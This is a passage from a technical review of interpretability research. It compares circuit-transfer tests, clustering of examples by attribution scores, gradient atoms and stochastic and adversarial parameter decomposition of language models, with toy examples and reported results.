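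Let Cᵢ be the circuit for variant i, Dⱼ the test prompts for variant j, and f the faithfulness. The shortfall from using the wrong variant's circuit is

Δ(i→j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ).

Some shortfall could be due to chance, because each variant has only 200 test prompts. Rai and colleagues drew two random samples from the same test prompts, with repeats allowed, and measured how much one circuit's score differed between them. They did this 2,000 times for each variant. The variant's noise floor is the difference that only 5% of these comparisons exceeded. A transfer fails if its shortfall exceeds both variants' noise floors.

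In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the circuit for IOI with letters scored 0.66 on prompts with names, where the names circuit scored 0.93. In the other direction, the names circuit scored 0.76 on letters and the letters circuit scored 0.84. The shortfalls are about 0.27 and 0.08, and the larger noise floor is 0.058, so neither circuit transfers. Across three models, the results for 136 pairs were:

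| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect it. Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs with no transfer as the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Three of these pairs compare names with letters in IOI, one in each model. Another three compare entity-binding questions about the last of eight boxes with questions about an earlier box.

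One-way transfer is harder to interpret. One mechanism might include the other, or the two might partly overlap. One search might also have simply found a better circuit. In GPT-2, the circuit found using IOI prompts that name the giver first scored 0.85 on prompts with both name orders, while the circuit found using both orders scored only 0.73 on the same prompts.

The test also doesn't penalize scores that overshoot 1. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for questions about the eighth box scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, while the first-box circuit scored 0.80 on them. This counts as a successful transfer, although 1.22 is no closer to 1 than 0.80 is. In the other direction, the first-box circuit scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth box, compared with 0.93 for the eighth-box circuit.

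The noise floor accounts for variation from the choice of test prompts but not from the search for the circuit. When Rai and colleagues found two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's examples, the circuits shared 58% of all the edges in either one. The median overlap was nearly the same, 55%, between variants with one-way transfer, and 45% for the seven pairs with no transfer.

Even a small overlap between circuits wouldn't prove that the network uses different mechanisms for different inputs. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a mask to find an indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2, then trained another with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. Each circuit answered every prompt correctly with everything outside it set to zero, but the two shared only 96 of 2,351 edges (4.1%).

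Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task coexist in the network. But removing the first circuit's edges from the full network reduced accuracy to 46%, even though more than 90% of the second circuit remained. The few shared edges may be essential, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the network is switched off, in which case the search may have created a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

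In either case, a search can return one of many circuits that work. A circuit for IOI with names might fail on letters only because the search found edges that suit names, even if another circuit of the same size would have worked for both. The mixing experiment found such shared circuits even for unrelated tasks.

### Sorting before averaging

Suppose a network computes a² − b² by squaring first on two inputs and by factoring first on two others. With invented scores for one edge from each route, averaging would work like this:

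| Input | Edge used for squaring | Edge used for factoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

A circuit based on the average contains both edges. If we put inputs 1 and 2 in one group and inputs 3 and 4 in another, the averages are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and each group gets a circuit with only the edge it uses. We can form these groups from the scores alone, without knowing about squaring or factoring.

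Rai and colleagues do the same with all the edges of a real network, which number about 32,000 in GPT-2 and a million in Llama-3.1-8B:

1. Calculate every edge's attribution score separately for each example.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. Marked edges get a 1 and the others get a 0.
3. Compress each list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the examples differ most.
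4. Divide the examples into groups with k-means.
5. Average the original scores within each group and find a circuit for each.

They tested this on mixtures of about 1,000 examples, without giving the method each example's task or variant. When the examples came from different tasks, the method produced 7 groups for GPT-2, 7 for Qwen2.5 and 11 for Llama-3.1, and every group contained examples from only one task. In GPT-2, the circuits for sequence completion worked well on that task and scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, while the IOI circuits did the reverse. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked on both tasks, as expected from the mixing experiment.

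However, "10 + 50 =" differs so much in length and wording from a sentence about Mary and John that sorting the prompts by their text alone might also work. Comparing the two methods would show whether attribution scores contribute anything beyond the text.

Separating variants of one task is a harder test. On the seven pairs of variants with no transfer, all of the IOI examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples went into groups made up mostly of their own variant. For four of these pairs, different groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth pair showed this pattern more weakly. Random grouping produced a boundary between variants for two of the seven pairs. On the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently separate the variants' circuits better than random grouping did.

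The method normally chooses the number of groups with a statistic that compares how tightly the examples cluster with how tightly random points would. For these mixtures, the statistic typically gave about ten groups when there were only two or three variants, so Rai and colleagues supplied the number of variants themselves.

A clean group doesn't necessarily have a separate mechanism either. In some sequence-completion prompts, the final name in the sequence is enough to determine the next one, while in others the model has to look further back. In Llama-3.1, the method produced a group in which 199 of the 200 examples were of the first kind. But all the sequence-completion circuits transferred in both directions, so there's little reason to think this group uses a different mechanism. Rai and colleagues describe the groups as hypotheses to test.

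### How the scores affect the groups

The groups can only be as good as the attribution scores they are based on. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared integrated gradients with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer. For the same example, the two methods' scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23%, less than the 56% overlap between the circuits that integrated gradients found for different tasks. Groups based on one method might therefore differ considerably from groups based on the other.

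Whether a network seems to treat a task's examples similarly or differently also depends on the size of the components that make up the circuits. When Li and Subramani built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, a median of 89% of each example's circuit consisted of components that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's examples. With individual neurons, the median was 4%.

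*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) groups circuits using more detailed information than a list of their components. Its method starts from the components that directly promote the right answer and works backwards through the attention heads. At each head, it looks for the signals that make the head attend to a particular word. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one direction that the head reads. The method removes the most important signals one by one until the head's attention to that word falls below a threshold, and adds the removed signals to the circuit.

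In GPT-2, the resulting IOI circuits fell into two groups by which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups by the wording of the prompt. The grouping by Rai and colleagues also roughly separated the two name orders in GPT-2, but not in the larger models.

Franco and colleagues also described how the groups differ. The same head in GPT-2 copies the right name to the output in both groups, but it receives different signals. Earlier heads mark the right name as the second item of a pair if it comes second, but if it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. These descriptions are less certain than the grouping, because a language model wrote them and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had descriptions that passed a statistical check.

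### Alternatives rather than steps

All these methods separate alternative mechanisms that a model uses on different inputs, but they don't separate successive steps on the same input. If every question in a dataset requires the model to find a song's performer and then the performer's spouse, the edges for both steps can have high scores on every question. Sorting the questions won't separate these steps. Separating them would require sorting the edges or components instead, as Arora and colleagues did with neurons.

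A well-chosen mixture of prompts might help find an intermediate step. Suppose half the prompts ask for the spouse of John Lennon and the other half ask for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Edges that appear only in the second group's circuit would be candidates for the step that finds the performer. But a researcher has to suspect that this step exists before designing the mixture.

The scores are also still computed starting from the output. Rai and colleagues don't have to specify which examples belong together, but they do need to know the correct answer and an alternative, because they trace the difference between the logits of the two.

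### Grouping examples by their training gradients

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) groups examples without choosing a task or a pair of answers to compare. It uses the gradient of the training loss with respect to the network's weights, which shows how the weights would have to change to improve on a particular example. Rosser calculated this gradient for each of the 5,000 instruction-response pairs used to fine-tune Gemma-3 4B. The fine-tuning trained only a small set of about 2.2 million added weights.

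After compressing the gradients and correcting for how sensitive the loss is to each direction, Rosser wrote each one as a combination of a few shared directions, called atoms:

ĝᵢ ≈ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ dⱼ.

Here ĝᵢ is the processed gradient for example i, dⱼ is an atom, and most of the coefficients αᵢⱼ are zero. The method uses the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, but it breaks down gradients instead of activations. An example can belong to several atoms at once, whereas k-means puts it in a single group.

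An atom's coherence is the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 examples that use it most. The five most coherent of the 500 atoms corresponded to short factual questions (0.73), grammar editing (0.67), yes/no questions (0.65), simple arithmetic (0.64) and sorting items into categories (0.61). Only 43 atoms scored above 0.1, and Rosser considers most of the others noise or overly broad mixtures.

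The atoms affect behaviour. Moving the weights along the atom for bulleted lists raised the share of responses with bullets from 33% to 94%, and moving them the other way reduced it to zero. That atom's coherence was only 0.10, so an atom with low coherence can still affect behaviour.

However, the atoms mostly represent kinds of task or response format, not steps within a task. The atom for simple arithmetic, for instance, doesn't separate working out the last digit from estimating the size of the sum. Similar gradients show that two examples call for similar changes to the weights, but not that the network already processes them in the same way. Rosser doesn't have to name a behaviour in advance, but every gradient is computed from the loss on a known response.

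## Splitting the weights without naming a task

Parameter decomposition needs only inputs, unlike Rosser's gradient atoms, which also need known responses. The method looks for a way to split a network's weights into pieces so that any given input needs only a few of them. Training compares the output of those few pieces with the network's own output, so it doesn't require the right answer, a second prompt or a guess about the intermediate steps.

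Write all the network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ. A parameter component is another list of the same length, and the components add up to the original:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The relevant weights may be scattered over many neurons and layers, but they still form a single direction in the space of all the network's weights. Removing that direction should change the output for inputs that require the fact and for no others.

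### Three requirements and three loss terms

Countless sets of components add up to θ. The whole network could be one component, or every neuron could be its own. Braun and colleagues therefore add two more requirements, that each input needs few components and that each component is simple. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (January 2025), minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

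| Requirement | Loss term |
|---|---|
| The components add up to the weights | mean squared difference between θ and Σ P_c |
| Few components are enough for each input x | D( f(x; θ), f(x; κ) ) |
| Each component is simple | Σ \|λ\|ᵖ, with p between 0 and 1 |

Here f(x; θ) is the network's normal output, and κ is the sum of the k components that matter most for x. D is a measure of how far apart two outputs are, such as the KL divergence.

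The λ in the last row are the singular values of the active components' matrices. A matrix's rank is the number of its non-zero singular values. A rank-one matrix is the simplest kind, since it responds to only one direction in its input and produces output along only one direction. With p = 0.5, singular values of 1 and 1 give a penalty of 2, while 1.41 and 0 give 1.19, so the penalty favours low rank.

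The method chooses the k components using gradient attribution. It calculates how the network's outputs would change with each weight and uses these gradients to score every component. It then runs the network again with only the top k components and adjusts them to reproduce the original output. Using attribution brings back its errors. For example, saturation may cause the method to leave out a component that the network needs.

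### A network with five known parts

The standard test is a small network that squeezes five inputs into two numbers and then recovers them:

x̂ = ReLU( WᵀWx + b ).

Few of the inputs are active at once. W has two rows and five columns, one for each input, and training can arrange the columns as a regular pentagon. Suppose the columns have length 1.2, every entry of b is −0.45, and only the first input is active, with a value of 1 (these numbers are invented). Keeping just the first column of W has no effect on the output:

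| | All of W | First column only |
|---|---|---|
| The two numbers in the middle | 1.2, 0 | 1.2, 0 |
| After multiplying by Wᵀ | 1.44, 0.44, −1.17, −1.17, 0.44 | 1.44, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| After adding b and applying ReLU | 0.99, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.99, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The five columns are therefore good candidates for the network's true parts. They add up to W, each has rank one, and only the columns for an input's active entries affect the output. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, would give at most two pieces because W has only two rows.

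Braun and colleagues recovered all five columns. These pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. The result was also fragile, because they had to take the attributions from the decomposed network instead of the original, a change that did not help in other settings.

### Removing pieces by random amounts

The attribution-based method also needs as much memory for each component as for the whole network, and its user has to choose k without knowing how many components an input uses. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) describes a replacement that uses neither k nor attribution scores.

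Their method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Each piece reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c. For a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix, storing a piece takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, as the five-column example requires.

A small trained network predicts each piece's causal importance g on the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). The method then multiplies the piece by

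m = g + (1 − g) · r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays fully on, while a piece with g = 0 can end up anywhere between off and on. Training penalises any resulting change in the output, and also penalises high values of g. The cheapest solution is to mark a piece as important only when removing some of it would do damage.

The random amounts matter because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes every supposedly unimportant piece at once would miss their effects. With random multipliers of 0.9 and 0.2, the logit shifts by 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1, which shows that neither piece is safe to remove.

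Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known columns almost perfectly. Cosine similarity measures their direction, and a length ratio of 1 means they have the right size:

| Toy network | Attribution-based: cosine | Attribution-based: length ratio | Stochastic: cosine | Stochastic: length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 numbers in the middle | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 numbers | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
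| 5 inputs, 2 numbers, extra matrix | – | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 inputs, 10 numbers, extra matrix | – | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The extra matrix in the last two rows is an identity matrix, which passes the numbers in the middle through unchanged. The attribution-based method failed on this version. The stochastic method found the columns of W and split the identity matrix into exactly as many pieces as its rank.

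The correct parts of a toy network aren't always known. One harder toy network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. Both methods split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per function. For the matrix leading out, the attribution-based method again found about 100 parts, while the stochastic method found 50 pieces that are active together and so seem to form one large part.

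Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure beforehand which answer was right. They now favour the single part and blame the earlier result on a bad choice of k, partly because the new decomposition matches the network's weights more closely. But their method also produced roughly one piece per function when they set the penalty on importance too high. Its developers later attributed this to a mathematical error that allowed slightly negative importances. For that matrix, at least, the test isn't independent evidence for the method, because they used the method's result to help decide what the right answer was.

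### An intermediate step in a toy transformer

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tested the stochastic method on a network with a clear intermediate step. The network reads a sequence in which a special marker appears twice, the second time at the end. It has to output the token that followed the first marker. With two attention layers of one head each, it can do this in two steps:

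1. The token after the first marker attends to the marker and records that it comes next.
2. The final marker attends to the token with that record and copies its identity.

The record never appears in the output, and the decomposition had no label for it. In the first layer, the method examined the three matrices that produce the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, and the values, which determine what information it copies. It found one piece in each matrix. The query piece was important at the token after the marker, and the key and value pieces were important at the marker, as step 1 requires.

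The second layer again had one query piece and one key piece, in the right places. The value matrix had 11 pieces, probably because one direction isn't enough to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

This is good evidence that the method can find an intermediate step without a prior guess at what it is, although Christensen and Smith built the task so that they already knew what to look for. The decomposition reproduced the second layer's attention (KL divergence 0.002) much more closely than the first layer's (0.385).

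They then tried GPT-2 small on two sentences, one linking Kobe Bryant to basketball and the other linking Tiger Woods to golf. Of the 96 active pieces, two in the first MLP block responded only to parts of Bryant's name and one only to "Woods". Suppressing either athlete's pieces in the original model made it much less likely to predict his sport and had little effect on the other sentence. With so few examples, however, most pieces are unused, and training can turn them into a circuit that the original model never had. Christensen and Smith try to prevent this by replacing only some layers at a time.

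### Searching for the worst ablation

Random ablations can miss combinations that do serious damage. Suppose 50 supposedly unimportant pieces each add 0.1 to a logit and another 50 each subtract 0.1. Their total effect is zero when all of them are on or all are off. Random multipliers typically shift the logit by only about 0.3, but keeping the first 50 and removing the rest shifts it by 5.

In 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added a search for such combinations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses gradient ascent to find the multipliers that change the output most. The search can't reduce any multiplier below the piece's importance g, so it leaves fully important pieces alone. The loss now has five terms:

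loss = β₁ · D(worst multipliers found) + β₂ · D(random multipliers) + β₃ · Σ gᵖ + β₄ · F + β₅ · (size of the remainder)².

The remainder is the part of the original matrix that the pieces don't capture. The method keeps it as an extra piece, so the total equals the original matrix exactly, but always treats it as unimportant.

F penalizes frequent use. Without it, the method could merge two unrelated mechanisms into one rank-one piece without incurring a penalty. If each mechanism is important 7 times in a batch, they have 14 uses in total whether or not they are merged. F multiplies each use of a piece by log₂(1 + the piece's number of uses), so the penalty is 14 × log₂ 8 = 42 for the separate pieces and 14 × log₂ 15 ≈ 55 for the merged one.

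Testing many combinations also rules out a kind of cheating, in which each training input gets its own component, chosen to reproduce the right output and marked as important only for that input. This would work perfectly if all the other components were off, but the result would be a lookup table from which we would learn nothing about the network. It would be like the codebook in the proof by Sutter and colleagues, which could match any algorithm to any network. Under random or adversarial ablation, components meant for other inputs are also partly on, and they ruin the output.

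### A small language model in 9,972 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of those weights, and left out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, but training used only 9,972. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) had some importance at a given position in the text.

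To check the result, they measured how well the model still predicted text. The last column shows how far into its training the original model had been when it predicted equally well:

| What stays on | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

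So the 205 pieces leave out much of what the model learned, though the result is still respectable by the field's standards. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features gave performance equivalent to a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The two figures are comparable only if both models used their training compute about equally well.

The adversarial test gave less encouraging results. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. Ablating some combinations of "unimportant" pieces therefore changes the output greatly.

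Bushnaq and colleagues think they can improve on this, but they don't want complete robustness. A thorough search can combine many tiny, accidental effects, as in the example with 100 pieces, so complete robustness would require keeping pieces that matter only under very unusual ablations. They suggest requiring enough robustness for the ablations that researchers plan to make. They say they don't know how much robustness is needed to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model.

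VPD was also compared with transcoders, the wide replacement layers used to build the feature graphs for the Dallas question. When each method replaced all four MLP blocks, VPD degraded the model's predictions less for the same number of active parts. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained on each layer's activations. When both used the same objective, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though its results held up better on objectives it hadn't been trained on.

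A clearer advantage of VPD is that extra capacity doesn't make it split the pieces further. With half to four times as many pieces available, it used 6,500 to 7,000 each time (counted slightly differently from above), whereas the number of features the transcoders used grew almost in proportion to their size. VPD's stability is useful when looking for steps, because a step shouldn't break into more parts just because the researcher allowed for more.

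### Attention that spans several heads

Unlike the feature graphs, which froze the attention patterns, VPD can split up the attention score itself. For every pair of a query piece and a key piece, the contribution is

(activation of the query piece at the current word) × (match between the pieces at that distance) × (activation of the key piece at the earlier word).

The contributions of all the pairs add up to the score. In the model's second attention layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found that one pair accounts for much of the attention to recent words. Both pieces are important at more than 96% of positions and have weights in several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent words across those heads, while removing other query pieces made no noticeable difference. A method that treats each head as a unit would have split this mechanism into several parts.

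Another query piece is active on verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains", but is usually important only after words such as "it" or "there". Together with two key pieces, one for "it" and another mainly for "there", it detects phrases such as "there is" and "it seems". This looks like an intermediate step that nobody named beforehand, although the detector sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. To show that it is a step towards some output, Bushnaq and colleagues would still need to trace how later layers use the result.

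### From "princess" to "her"

Bushnaq and colleagues built attribution graphs to follow a computation through all four layers. Each node in a graph is a piece of the weights. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The graph starts from that word, so this stage requires a chosen output, although the decomposition does not.

Each edge should measure only the direct effect of one piece on another. Suppose piece A affects piece C directly at a rate of 2, and also affects piece B at a rate of 3, which in turn affects C at a rate of 4. The ordinary gradient of C with respect to A is 2 + 3 × 4 = 14. To isolate the direct part, the method stops the backward pass at every piece except the source. B then counts as a constant, and the gradient is 2. The edge is

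attribution from A to C = (gradient with stops) × (activation of A) × (importance of A).

If A has an activation of 1.5 and an importance of 1, the edge is 3, whereas the ordinary gradient would give 21. A direct effect can still skip several layers, because everything a piece adds to the residual stream remains available to later pieces.

The two strongest paths lead to "her" from different words:

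- From "princess", two pieces in the first MLP block pass on information that seems to mean "female". A value piece and an output piece in the last attention layer carry it to "lost".
- From "lost", MLP pieces that respond to verbs make object pronouns more likely.

When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the attention output piece at the end of the "princess" path, the model's top prediction changed to "his". This is consistent with the path carrying information about gender, but the label "female" still comes from reading examples. One of the MLP pieces on the path is also active in unrelated contexts, including scientific ones.

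The number of pieces in the graph depends heavily on the test. Six pieces are enough if they only have to predict "her" by themselves, and they give it a probability of 0.895. That probability falls below 0.0005 if an adversarial search controls the other pieces. A graph trained to withstand such searches needs 150 pieces and keeps the probability at 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the small graph omits much of what the model does, including the suppression of other answers, and that many published circuits probably have the same flaw.

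Another prompt supports the use of adversarial ablation. After "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing certain pieces of the second attention layer from the full model reduces this to 0.015. In the graph for this prompt, removing the same pieces leaves the probability at about 1 if the unimportant pieces are off, but reduces it to 0.021 under adversarial ablation, so only the second of these graph tests shows that the model needs them.

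The same graph suggests that one attention layer brings information about the open bracket to "v", which helps the next attention layer look for an opening delimiter. However, the edges are gradients at a single input, so they can still underestimate a saturated effect. They also show how strongly one piece influences another, but not the function that connects them.

### Which pieces form a step?

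Each rank-one piece belongs to one matrix, but a step may need several matrices or more than one direction. For example, four pieces carry "female" from "princess" to "lost", and 50 pieces seem to form one part in the toy network with 50 neurons. Researchers can group the pieces by hand in toy networks because they know the answer.

For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces that tend to be important at the same positions, using whichever grouping gives the shortest description. This can't detect groups whose pieces are important at different positions. In the "princess" path, for example, the value piece is important at "princess" and the output piece at "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they tuned the grouping very little. They rarely used it because most single pieces were already interpretable.

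Grouping parts of the weights that are used together could also merge successive steps, such as finding a song's performer and then the performer's spouse. Varied training text should help separate them, because the model sometimes uses each step without the other.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025), by Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, splits gradients instead of weights. These gradients show how a measure of the difference between outputs would respond to changes in the weights. Like Rosser's method, it rebuilds each example's gradient from a few shared directions, according to Christensen and Smith. The directions can have a rank above one, so a single piece can cover more of a step from the start. But they don't have to add up to the network's weights, which removes one check on whether the pieces are real.

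### Steps that are always on

Parameter decomposition separates mechanisms because different inputs use different ones. It may therefore fail to separate steps that every input needs. Suppose a network factors a² − b², and its first matrix turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). Two different pairs of rank-one pieces add up to that matrix:

| Split | First piece's output | Second piece's output |
|---|---|---|
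| By step | (a + b, 0) | (0, a − b) |
| By input | (a, a) | (b, −b) |

With either split, both pieces are necessary except on special inputs, such as a = b or a = 0. The penalties on importance and rank therefore do little to favor the split that shows the addition and the subtraction. The toy identity matrix has the same ambiguity, since its pieces could point in any set of directions that adds up correctly.

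The developers reply that the method can find mechanisms in constant use, such as the attention to recent words. They accept that it would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if all were active at every position. In principle, it should separate circuits that are active often but not always, because doing so lowers the loss, but they are not sure that training would succeed. The recent-words example doesn't show whether it would, because it involves one nearly constant query piece and one nearly constant key piece in different matrices.

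### Whether sparse pieces are the right pieces

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether a learned decomposition reflects the model's computation or the objective used to train it. The paper instead studies models trained with most of their weights at zero, whose remaining weights researchers may be able to interpret one by one. This avoids the question only for models trained this way. For ordinary models, its results support the view that single weights are not a good unit of analysis.

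Bushnaq and colleagues concede that using few, simple pieces of the weights is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that they have no general measure of how simple a computation is. But they point out that any combination of the pieces is a valid set of weights for the original network. A transcoder, by contrast, has a different structure from the layer it replaces and can learn computations that the layer couldn't perform.

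*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) argues that weights alone don't determine which of many possible splits the model uses. It proposes splitting weights and activations together and describing each piece of the weights by the features it reads or writes. This is also meant to make decomposition practical in deeper models.

VPD's developers consider the approach more or less ready for larger models, but the evidence in their paper comes from a four-layer model that is small even compared with GPT-2. They suggest that decomposing a model on only part of its data might take much less compute. But choosing a part narrow enough to save much compute would probably require some idea of which behaviour to look for.
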